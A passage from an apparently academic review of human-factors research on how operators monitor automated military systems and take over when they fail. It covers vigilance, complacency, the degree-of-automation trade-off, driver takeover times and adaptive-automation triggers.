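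These accounts predict different declines in performance on military watches. A sonar operator listening for faint contacts in constant noise should get worse quickly if attention runs out, but more slowly if the problem is boredom and the search is absorbing. An operator flying a drone over an empty sea should get worse quickly if the problem is boredom, but more slowly if it is exhausted attention and she has few judgements to make. Warm and colleagues stress, however, that even dull watching is demanding.

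The remedies differ too. A commander who blames exhaustion would shorten watches, make contacts easier to see and take away extra duties. One who blames boredom might add duties, or let the drone operator choose where to point the camera. In the minutes after an alarm, a bored operator may recover quickly because she has something interesting to do, while an exhausted one has to take over with whatever attention she has left.

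An operator who reports fewer contacts may have become worse at seeing them, or she may want stronger evidence before reporting one after hours without a real contact. Researchers can tell which by also counting false alarms. If false alarms fall along with detections, she has probably become more cautious, but if only detections fall, she has become worse at telling contacts from noise. Practice contacts might correct excessive caution, but Bainbridge warns against faking failures of the computer itself, because operators would stop trusting it.

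### Complacency and automation bias

Even a rested and interested operator may not check a machine that usually works. This is complacency, which involves "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", according to a definition from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System quoted in MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021). The vigilance decrement grows during a watch, but complacency grows with the machine's record of reliable operation, so an operator can be complacent in the first minute of her shift. Complacency should also drop sharply after a failure, because people lose trust in automation quickly and regain it slowly.

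The word "unjustified" is hard to apply. Suppose an operator supervises four boats, three of which have run for 1,000 hours without a fault. She spends most of her time on the fourth and misses a failure on one of the other three. She may still have divided her attention sensibly. To show that she was complacent, an investigator would need to work out how often she should have checked that boat, given its failure rate and her other tasks, because without that standard any missed failure looks like complacency in hindsight.

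*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation, or its lack of an alert, over other evidence. Slides from 2021 on the National Academies website connect both complacency and automation bias to the first level of situation awareness, noticing what is happening. Complacent people stop looking at the process, while people with automation bias do what the automation recommends without looking at the data behind it.

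Bias matters because a human check adds less safety if the machine influences the person doing the checking. Suppose a targeting system is wrong in 5% of cases, and an operator judging independently would miss a tenth of its errors. Together they would get 0.5% of cases wrong. If she sees the machine's answer first and accepts 60% of its errors, that rate rises sixfold, to 3%. According to the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, a faulty decision aid can make people more likely to err, and consulting it can slow them down.

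### Four stages of automation

How badly a failure hurts may depend on which part of the work the machine was doing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide automation into four stages, each of which can run at a low or a high level. For an air-defence battery, with each row adding to the automation in the rows above, the stages might look like this:

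| Stage | What the machine does | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Points the radar and filters out clutter | Identifies the track, chooses a response and fires |
| Information analysis | Classifies the track as a missile | Decides whether to engage, and fires |
| Decision and action selection | Recommends an interceptor and a moment to fire | Accepts or rejects the recommendation, and fires |
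| Action implementation | Launches the interceptor | Watches, and stops it if she can |

The *degree of automation* rises as the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the prediction that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but performance suffers more when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

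Researchers expect an operator's readiness to fall most steeply when the machine moves from analysing information to choosing actions. An operator who has to choose must put the facts together and compare her options, which keeps her understanding of the situation current. If she only has to approve the machine's choice, she can skip that work, and probably will when she is busy.

An operator's readiness may depend more on whether the automation makes the choices than on how late a stage is automated. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist reports that people keep their situation awareness more easily when automation gathers information or carries out tasks than when it generates options or selects among them. An operator who picks a drone's waypoints should therefore be better prepared to take over than one whose drone picks them, even though both drones fly themselves.

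Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) dispute the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They tested it with professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator and found no support for it in the operators' performance. Wickens and colleagues reply that the test involved the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant failed while the software helping the operators kept working.

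For a drone crew, this is the difference between an engine failure that the software diagnoses correctly and one that it attributes to the wrong engine. The theory predicts that heavy automation will do harm when the diagnosis is wrong, but more automation may well help when it is correct. The reply narrows the theory reasonably, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs among professionals, which Wickens and colleagues accept is an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning also question more broadly whether models based on stages of human information processing describe how operators of complex systems behave.

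### The machine as a teammate

Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, are less concerned with how much the machine does than with how well it coordinates with people. In their view, joint work starts with an agreement to cooperate and then depends on three conditions:

- *Common ground.* Both parties share the knowledge and assumptions that the work relies on, and repair them when they drift apart.
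- *Mutual predictability.* Each can anticipate what the other will do.
- *Directability.* Each can redirect the other when priorities change.

In the case of the drone with ice on its wing, the autopilot and the operator lacked common ground, meaning a shared understanding of the situation. The autopilot disconnected without any message to the operator about what its control movements had shown. A human copilot who had been holding right aileron for ten minutes would mention it before handing over.

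On this view, readiness depends on both the operator and the machine. A skilled and alert operator can be unready because the machine changed its plan without notifying her. She might also be ready without having done any of the flying, if the machine kept her informed, which is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on passive processing. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist combines the two ideas. It wants autonomous systems to share their status, their interpretation of the situation and their projections, and it wants airmen to have an active role.

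Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass (2007), in *Can Robots Be Teammates?*, object to the comparison, arguing that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people rely on in a teammate. A human wingman who loses track of the situation can often tell and say so, while an autopilot given the wrong weight carries on as normal. Calling a machine a teammate could do harm if it leads operators to expect this self-knowledge from the machine.

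Defenders can answer that the three conditions are design requirements, and that a drone can announce its next turn without having a mind. This answer works well for predictability. It also works for directability, although in a weapon system the operator's orders have to take priority. Common ground is harder to build because the machine would have to detect when the operator has misunderstood something, such as which drone she is looking at, and that requires some model of what she believes.

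### Predictions that separate the theories

Most of these theories predict that someone who has been supervising will do worse after a failure than someone who has been in control. An experiment that compares only those two people can't show which theory is right, because the supervisor has had less practice, less feedback, fewer decisions to make and more time to get bored. Researchers have to change one thing at a time:

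| Change | One prediction | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Give a watchkeeper an interesting extra task | Exhausted attention: she misses more contacts late in the watch | Boredom: she misses fewer |
| Show a supervisor everything a manual operator would see and feel, but leave the choices to the machine | Weak feedback: she takes over almost as well as the manual operator | Passive processing: she is still slow to understand the situation |
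| Have the machine announce its plans while the supervisor only listens | Teaming: she takes over faster | Passive processing: she improves little |
| Have the machine carry out actions that the operator chooses | Degree of automation: she takes over worse than if she had done everything by hand | Loss of choice: she takes over about as well |
| Drill a supervisor in manual control every week | Skill loss: her takeovers return almost to normal | No current picture: she handles the vehicle smoothly but is slow to decide what to do |

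AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes joint activity testing, a method that suits the teaming view. Researchers measure how people perform alongside strong, mediocre and poor AI to learn how the two perform together when the AI is wrong.

Endsley's conundrum implies that takeovers will get worse as failures become rarer, and this is the hardest prediction to test. Researchers would have to vary the failure rate and keep everything else the same. At 1 failure in 1,000 missions, they would need about 50,000 missions to observe 50 takeovers. Laboratories therefore make their machines fail far more often than real ones do. If Endsley is right, this makes participants readier than real operators would be.

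## Laboratory and simulator experiments on monitoring and taking over

Experimenters stage the automation failures themselves, so they know exactly when each one occurred, what the screen showed and how long each participant took to notice. The results are less clear-cut than the theories, and most participants have been students.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested complacency with 24 adults and a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a moving symbol centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges and reset any pointer that drifted out of place. Sometimes the computer failed silently, missing a drifting pointer while a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key.

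Each person completed 12 ten-minute blocks over four sessions. Each block had 16 faults, in which a pointer drifted. In one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant, and it caught 14 of the 16 faults for half the group and 9 for the other half. In the second group, the number it caught alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Average reliability was the same in both groups, so they differed only in how consistent the computer was.

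Both groups did about equally well in the first block. In every later block, the people with the inconsistent computer caught significantly more of the faults it missed. After the fourth block they were catching over 80%, while the other group's rate stayed low. People whose computer always missed seven faults per block were no more watchful than people whose computer always missed two. Consistent performance seems to have made people less watchful, whether or not the computer was good at catching faults.

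The researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes. The group that was accustomed to constant reliability improved but did not reach the other group's level, so even a complete breakdown did not fully undo its complacency in that time.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that the difference in failure detection between constant and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when people had only the gauges to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently under either kind of reliability. Complacency in these experiments therefore seems to be a way of dividing limited attention among tasks. It should be a bigger problem for an operator supervising four boats than for one watching a single display.

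The instructions in the 1992 experiment also drew participants' attention away from the gauges. The researchers told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to catch anything the computer missed. The instructions can't explain the gap between the groups, since both heard the same ones, but they make the detection rates a poor guide to how well a crew with different orders would monitor automation.

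A gap of this kind matters even if the computer is fairly good. Suppose the computer catches 87.5% of faults and the operator catches 80% of the rest. Together they miss 2.5% of all faults. If the operator catches only 40% of the rest, they miss 7.5%, three times as many.

People may also accept a wrong answer from an automated aid. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Manzey's group, in which participants diagnosed faults using an occasionally unreliable aid. The aid improved their diagnoses and left them more attention for a second task. But when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half the participants followed it. Those with the most automated version also did worse when they had to return to manual work.

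### Long, quiet missions

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied supervisors who had very little to do, unlike the participants with the gauges, who were always occupied. These supervisors oversaw several simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

Participants became less able to keep their attention on the task over the four hours, and they were distracted for almost half of that time. Yet Cummings and colleagues found that they generally became faster at reacting to events generated by the system. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the mission but finished only 1% behind the best. This person switched back to the task often enough to help the automation when necessary.

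Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently. This is encouraging for work that can wait, such as approving a new search area, but less so for failures that trigger no alert. An operator who glances at a display every five minutes, and must notice a failure within 30 seconds, will be in time for about one failure in ten, however efficiently she switches.

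In a 2019 experiment that kept people somewhat busier, 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours, after about an hour of training. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, software marked tanks for attack, and the student had 20 seconds to decide whether it had marked enemy tanks and left friendly ones unmarked. Enemy and friendly tanks differed slightly in proportions and gun length. In the easier task, the student counted green diamonds on a map. The software's recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for 67 students and 60% of the time for the other 64.

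With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tanks held fairly steady for 45 minutes and then fell for the next hour. At its lowest, between 90 and 105 minutes, it was about two standard deviations below its level in the first 15 minutes. With the more reliable software, the lowest point was about one standard deviation below the starting level. Both groups recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. Performance at counting diamonds showed no comparable lasting decline.

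This partly supports the theory that monitoring exhausts attention, because performance fell more on the harder task, and fell most when the software was poor. But exhausted attention should not recover during 15 minutes of the same work. The prospect of finishing probably revived the students, who could see their drones nearing the ends of their routes, whereas a drone crew whose relief is late has no such prospect.

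The timing is also less certain than it appears from the averages. Each student made only seven to nine decisions of each type in each 15-minute period, so a few difficult pictures could shift a result. In both groups, accuracy at counting diamonds dipped in the second and fourth periods and partly or fully recovered in the third, probably because some pictures were harder rather than because the students were tired.

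On the tank task, students relied on the software less as time went on, although the researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more. They trusted it too much at the start and too little by the end. One explanation is that checking the software's advice had become a chore. Students also left more images unexamined after the first 45 minutes. A tired operator may therefore ignore good advice as well as accept bad advice, and a designer who guards only against automation bias will miss the first error.

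More automation does not reliably give a supervisor spare capacity. Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, varied the number of extra tasks and the level of automation in a simulation of several drones. Extra tasks raised workload and distress. The level of automation changed how much people relied on the software, but not how hard they felt they were working.

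### When the automation stops working

Besides testing whether people notice problems while monitoring automation, researchers have taken the automation away and measured what people can do without it. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, an expert system helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People took longer to decide in the conditions where they had less situation awareness. Decision time and situation awareness both got worse as the expert system did more of the work and people kept less control over the decisions.

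*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) later compared many ways of dividing a control task between person and computer, and found a different pattern. More automation generally went with better situation awareness and a heavier workload, but it made almost no consistent difference to manual performance after a failure. Even in studies by Endsley, who did most to develop the theory, the effect therefore depended on the task.

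Short periods of automation may do no harm. Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 people take back a task four times, each time after ten minutes of automation, and found no significant loss of performance. However, only six people took back each task, and the handovers took place in a quiet laboratory at times they knew in advance.

*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* (2025) describes a more demanding test, in which twenty students at Beijing Jiaotong University did a standard multitasking exercise meant to represent drone operation. They tracked a target by hand while software handled the gauges, radio settings and fuel pumps. In nine of their ten six-minute trials, the software stopped doing one, two or all three of these jobs for one, two or three one-minute periods.

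As failures became more frequent or affected more jobs, the students tracked the target less accurately, reported a higher workload and trusted the software less. These effects did not grow evenly. For example, trust fell significantly when two jobs failed instead of one, but not when three failed instead of two.

Tracking was the only job the software never did. The experiment therefore measured how a software failure in one task disturbs manual work on another, and it gives little evidence of how well students did the jobs they took over. It is still relevant to a fighter pilot with uncrewed wingmen, who may fly her own aircraft worse when a wingman's automation fails.

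The researchers also concluded that failures raised workload by lowering trust. Their data fit this explanation, but the students rated trust and workload at the end of the same trial, so a heavy workload may equally have lowered their trust.

The researchers measured situation awareness by freezing the screen without warning and asking the students what had been on it, and they detected no change. They suspect that their exercise, a series of short, unrelated tasks, gave the students little to understand. If so, the null result is not reassuring, because the exercise was poorly suited to detecting the loss of understanding that makes drone takeovers hard.

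### Pooling 18 experiments

Single experiments disagree about the lumberjack effect, so the case for it rests mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of the researchers who later replied to Jamieson and Skraaning published it with a colleague. According to Wickens and colleagues, the meta-analysis confirmed that more automation helped while it worked but hurt when it failed.

A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, but few of the 18 experiments had reported them, so the researchers used rankings instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, and then by result, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical), and averaged the agreement across experiments.

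| Outcome | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistently the results point in one direction, not how large the harm is. Suppose an experiment has three levels of automation, and people take over significantly more slowly at the highest level than at the other two. Its performance score is −0.82 whether they were slower by half a second or half a minute. The −0.34 therefore cannot be used to work out how much time to allow for a takeover.

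The evidence is also weaker for failures than for normal operation. The benefit while automation works is beyond reasonable doubt. The harm after a failure was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for harm (p = 0.03). A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for situation awareness was weaker still.

Designers have taken most interest in a follow-up analysis of six experiments in which the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation between this change and performance after a return to manual work was −0.90, which suggests that operators lose most when automation starts to choose actions. Yet only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after that return, and both came from one research group, two of whose members helped to write the meta-analysis. Theory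 gives a good reason to expect a drop at that point, but other laboratories need to repeat the finding before anyone uses the number to design a targeting system.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students, one tested Air Force participants who were new to the task, and three tested experts. The researchers found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but they were unlikely to detect an effect with only three experiments on experts.

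### Licensed operators in a realistic simulator

Critics argued that results from students doing simple tasks would not hold for professionals in a complex plant. Jamieson and Skraaning tested this with licensed nuclear crews in a full control-room simulator. A computerised system helped the crews through the steps for testing the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked with the system at three degrees of automation and also without it. In the failure scenario, a valve failed to close.

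The degree of automation made no measurable difference to how the crews dealt with the valve or to their workload. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Besides objecting that the valve failed while the software kept working, Wickens and colleagues raise four other points:

- *The measure of awareness.* The questionnaire tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
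- *The crews' own opinions.* Asked directly, the operators reported more of the problems of being out of the loop when the automation was higher.
- *The number of crews.* There were eight in each counterbalanced condition, which may be too few to reveal a difference.
- *Normal operation.* The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off.

Wickens and colleagues are right about the measure of awareness, and their point weakens the most striking result. The small number of crews also limits what the results can show. If researchers test each of eight crews under two conditions, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 1.2 standard deviations. It would detect a difference of half a standard deviation less than a quarter of the time, so a finding of "no effect" here does not rule out a moderate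 effect.

The operators' opinions are harder to interpret. They may have noticed a real loss that the performance measures missed, or they may have felt out of the loop but coped anyway, as trained crews sometimes do. The lack of a measure of routine performance matters least for military takeovers, because few people dispute that automation helps while it works.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. They had already argued, in a reply to Kaber, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. On this view, researchers can't predict what an operator will do in a real plant from experiments on simple tasks. But if complex systems are essentially unpredictable, a drone squadron can also learn very little from Jamieson and Skraaning's own nuclear simulator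 results.

Researchers also disagree about whether situation awareness is worth measuring. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the concept against de Winter and Eisma, who cite findings that measures of it correlate poorly with performance. If the critics are right, the nuclear crews' higher scores and the lower scores in some of the 18 experiments are both weak evidence of how well people take over. People's actions after the failure are better evidence on either view.

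Several things could explain why the nuclear crews did not show the effect. Their software never misled them. They had years of training in the plant itself, so they could judge a valve without the software's help. They also worked in crews, so one person could follow the procedure while another watched the plant. The sample may also have been too small to reveal the effect.

An experiment could separate these explanations by putting the same crews in the same simulator and having the software silently skip a step. If the crews with more automation do worse, the kind of failure was the reason. If they do equally well, and there are enough crews to detect a moderate difference, training or teamwork probably protects them. Repeating the test with single licensed operators would show how much of the protection comes from colleagues, which a commander would want to know before replacing a crew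 of three with one person. As of 2024, researchers at the Halden project in Norway had begun simulator experiments in which failures arise from the way the automated system works as a whole, rather than from one broken part.

### How long drivers take

Driving studies give takeover times in seconds, which neither side of the dispute does. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until it meets roadworks or loses the lane markings, then sounds an alarm. Takeover time runs from the alarm, or from the hazard if no alarm sounds, until the driver first steers, brakes or otherwise takes control.

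Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, and averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device such as a phone or had been looking at another task. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, so practised participants' times will underestimate how long a driver's first takeover takes.

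Individual takeover times varied more where the average was long, so the average is an especially poor basis for a time budget when takeovers are slow.

Drivers need time to regain full control of a car after taking the wheel. In the simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane after the automation switched off. Steering was steadier when the automation switched off at regular, predictable times than when it did so because the driver had been looking away.

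At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35. Reporting that "drivers took over in under three seconds" correctly states how soon they took the controls, but misleadingly suggests that they were driving well by then. The same applies to a drone operator who sends her first command quickly. If that command is "stop" or "circle", a quick response may be enough, because the drone carries it out by itself. If she has to steer between obstacles by hand, her first input only begins the takeover, and she may need half a minute to steer well.

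These figures measure a favourable case, though military planners may be tempted to use them because so few others exist. The driver is sitting in her only vehicle, with the road in view and the wheel within reach. She can feel the vehicle move and usually knows what manoeuvre it was carrying out. A remote operator may first have to find out which of her vehicles triggered the alarm. In the time budget for the drone boat, 2.7 seconds would be a reasonable guess for reaching the controls, but a very poor one for access, orientation and decision together.

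Most of these experiments also stage similar failures. In a 2024 review, Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 driving studies and found only two that used a systemic failure, such as automation working as intended outside the conditions it was built for. Most used sudden mode changes or takeover requests. Driving research therefore provides much more evidence about how people respond to an alarm than about how they handle a problem the automation masks, such as ice on a wing that an autopilot compensates for until it no longer can.

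More recent work has not settled how partial automation affects drivers before any takeover. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some researchers found workload moved away from a healthy level when the car helped with the driving, while others found it much the same as in manual driving. Some researchers also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road.

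### Applying the results to military crews

The designs of three of these experiments give the following failure rates:

| Experiment | Participants and preparation | How often the automation went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges, Parasuraman and colleagues | 24 adults, 10 minutes of practice | 12 to 42 missed faults an hour |
| Four simulated drones, 2019 | 131 students, about an hour of training | 8 or 24 wrong recommendations an hour |
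| *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* | 20 students, 30 to 45 minutes of practice | 10 to 30 breakdowns an hour in trials with failures |

The most reliable gauge computer failed 12,000 times as often as a boat that fails once in 1,000 hours. People in the laboratory miss many failures even when they are this frequent. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could limit performance even with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable. Their experiment didn't test automation that reliable, so this is an extrapolation, but the direction is plausible because people would have even less to keep them alert.

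Failures may be harder to anticipate in the laboratory than in real life, because experimenters usually make them random. Participants can learn how often the machine fails but not when. A real operator may know that her drone's camera works poorly in fog and her boat's radar in heavy seas, so she can watch the machine closely in those conditions and relax a little in others. This knowledge does not help her with a new software fault that appears in good conditions.

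Trained crews may take over better than students because they understand the machine, have practised emergencies and may still have flying skills from earlier jobs. They may also trust the automation too much after months of seeing it work, an experience no student gets in an afternoon. The nuclear experiment suggests that professionals may not behave like students, but it does not show that they are immune to the same failures. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, collects data from both licensed operators and novices, and considers each source to have strengths and weaknesses. A drone unit can sensibly use student experiments to find out which failures deserve an expensive test with real crews.

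People supervising several vehicles probably monitor and take over less well than most of the experiments suggest. The gauge experiments found complacency when people had other work competing for their attention, and a supervisor of four boats always does. The vehicles may also fail together, since an enemy who jams satellite navigation can make all four boats lose their position at once. The earlier estimate that an operator would be busy during about 30% of failures assumed that each boat needed her at random times. If all four need her at once, she is unavailable to at least three of them. In the closest laboratory equivalent, the Beijing trials in which several jobs failed at the same time, each person had only one imaginary aircraft.

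None of these experiments involved a real enemy. A student who approved an attack on a friendly tank only got a lower accuracy score. An operator on duty may be frightened, and fear could sharpen her attention or narrow it to the wrong screen. An enemy can also choose when to attack. If an operator is distracted for half of a quiet four-hour watch, a random fault has an even chance of occurring while she is attentive. An attacker who has watched the unit's routine can wait for the hour when she is usually distracted, or send a decoy to one side of the display before attacking from the other.

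## Experiments on ways to keep operators ready

Researchers have tried four ways to keep an operator ready to take over: giving tasks back to her at intervals, making the automation adjust to her, showing her more of its reasoning, and letting her direct it through prepared plans. To take over successfully, she must notice the failure, understand it and act on it, but most of the experiments measured only one or two of these steps.

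### Brief manual periods

Operators may monitor an automated task better after doing it by hand for a few minutes. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using a flight simulation similar to the one in the 1992 gauge experiment. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did other tasks by hand while watching for engine malfunctions that a computer missed. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes before returning it to the computer. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly did so. In a control group, the computer monitored the engines throughout.

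Both groups with manual periods caught significantly more of the computer's failures afterwards. A Navy report edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, gives figures for the same design, with 18 participants who were not pilots. All the groups caught about 35% of failures during the first 40 minutes, and the two groups with a manual period caught about 62% after it. The report's wording could also mean that the rate improved by 62%, to about 57%. On either reading, these groups missed at least a third fewer failures than before.

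Experienced pilots caught more failures from the start, and they too improved after a period of manual control. The benefit faded with time, but another group that had two manual periods 20 minutes apart maintained its improved monitoring.

It is unclear why ten minutes of manual work helped. Participants may have got back into the habit of looking at the engine gauges. Dealing with malfunctions during the manual period may also have reminded them how often the engines malfunctioned. On a boat that fails once in 1,000 hours, ten minutes of manual work will almost never include a fault, so only the habit of looking could carry over. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some people a manual period without malfunctions.

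Manual periods also take a lot of time. If an operator with four boats steers each one by hand for ten minutes an hour, she spends 40 minutes of every hour steering, with less attention for the other three boats. Each manual period also adds two handovers, one to the operator and one back to the automation. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2013) gives the burden of these handovers as the reason alternating between manual and automatic control is problematic in the long term.

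Researchers disagree about how quickly control can alternate between operators and automation. *Pilot Performance and Preference for Short Cycles of Automation in Adaptive Function Allocation* concludes that very short cycles disrupt people who have several tasks. But in a 1991 experiment with 24 non-pilots, Parasuraman and colleagues found that short cycles helped, with no penalty when people returned to manual work. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as "short", since Morrison notes that the same cycle can be short for one task and long for another.

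Because these experiments measured only whether people reported malfunctions, they don't show that a drone operator who notices a failure sooner will also diagnose it correctly or fly the aircraft well. Regular manual work might also preserve flying skills, but that is a question for studies of refresher training.

### Automation that adjusts to the operator

Adaptive automation shifts work between the machine and the operator, partly to keep her workload within a suitable range. According to *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, too little work can do as much harm as too much. Each transfer of work needs a trigger, which can be an event, the operator's performance or signals from her body.

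Event triggers are the simplest kind. For instance, an aircraft might switch on all its defences when a missile appears. But the designers have to anticipate the event, and the rule applies whether or not the operator needs help.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The Effects of Level of Automation and Adaptive Automation on Human Performance*, tested how much a machine should do and for how long. Participants controlled a changing process while monitoring a gauge. The machine shared the main task for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level of automation. *The Effect of Level of Automation and Adaptive Automation on Performance*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, reports 30 participants.

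People performed the main task best with low-level automation. They understood the situation better with intermediate automation, but this did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. Increasing the share of time under automation mainly made the workload feel lighter and helped people monitor the gauge better. No single setting is therefore best for everything. Kaber and Endsley fixed the share of automated time in advance, so their results can't show whether a trigger would fire at the right moment.

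#### Triggers based on performance

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested a trigger for automation based on the operator's performance. Sixteen young adults each completed twelve five-minute reconnaissance missions, in which they identified targets seen by a drone, helped a ground vehicle past obstacles, answered radio calls and reported when icons moved on a map. In some missions, software took over target identification at the halfway point. In others, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

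| Measure | No automation | Automation always starts at halfway | Automation starts only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed after halfway | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly after halfway | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automation helped a great deal. The trigger appears to have helped further with map changes and workload, but its effect on the questions was not statistically significant.

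The trigger seems unlikely to have caused this extra benefit, though. Each participant flew four missions with it, 64 in all, and the software stayed off in only four of the 64. In the other 60, participants got the same help at the same time as when the software always started at halfway. Even if they had noticed every map change in the four missions without help, the average would have risen by less than four percentage points, and the difference was about 15. Something else must explain most of the difference, such as chance or participants' expectations of the software.

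This 2009 experiment took a task away from people who missed map changes, whereas the 1996 study gave a task back to people who monitored poorly. Either treatment can make sense, because bored operators need more to do and overloaded operators need less. But missed signals alone don't show whether an operator is bored or overloaded, so a trigger that only counts them may give an overloaded operator another task.

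#### Triggers based on physiology

Brain activity and eye movements might distinguish the two. In 2007, Wilson and Russell used several bodily signals and a neural network to decide when people in an uncrewed-vehicle task needed help. Chen and colleagues report that participants did better with this help than without automation, and better still when the researchers tuned the network to each individual. However, neither this experiment nor two similar ones showed an advantage over automation that stayed on all the time. None of the three compared bodily signals with a simpler trigger, such as the number of tasks waiting.

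One common trigger is an engagement index calculated from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp:

$$E = 20 \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \theta}$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\theta$ are the signal strengths in three frequency bands. Fast beta waves tend to accompany alertness, while the slower alpha and theta waves tend to accompany low arousal, so a higher index should mean a more engaged operator.

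Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested this index with 40 students in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. For half of them, their own brain signals switched a tracking task between manual and automatic. Each of the others received the sequence of switches that another student's brain signals had produced. Both groups therefore had the same switches, but only the first group's were timed to their own engagement. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but students prone to complacency had better situation awareness when their own signals controlled the switching, so the index may be useful for some people.

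The index is also slow to respond, because the software averaged it over 20 seconds. The drone boat operator in the earlier calculation had a time budget of 27 seconds. The index might suit gradual changes during a quiet watch, but it would probably respond too late in an emergency.

More recently, researchers have tried to predict situation awareness itself. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating from 31 people in a flight simulation. They paused the simulation 12 times and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time, covering what was happening, what it meant and what would come next. They then used the bodily signals to predict the scores and measured accuracy on data that the model had not seen:

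$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the model}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The main models scored 0.14 for noticing, 0.00 for understanding, 0.26 for anticipating and 0.36 for the total. A score of 0.36 means the typical error was only 20% smaller than from guessing the average. Combining separate predictions from each sensor raised the scores to 0.29 for understanding and 0.41 for the total. Using only brain activity and eye movements gave a score of 0.48 for the total.

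Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions may not yet be useful for intervening in real time. These scores may also be too optimistic for a new operator, because the models were trained on data from each person they were tested on. The researchers also averaged the score from each pause with those from neighbouring pauses, so training and test scores could share some of the same answers.

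#### False triggers and sudden changes

If overload is rare, an imperfect trigger mostly causes false alarms. In a 2006 experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, EEG sensors assessed workload correctly about 70% of the time. Suppose such a system checks an operator once a minute during a four-hour watch, and she is overloaded for 12 of the 240 minutes. If it is right 70% of the time whether or not she is overloaded, it will detect about 8 of those 12 minutes and raise about 68 false alarms, so about one alarm in nine will be justified.

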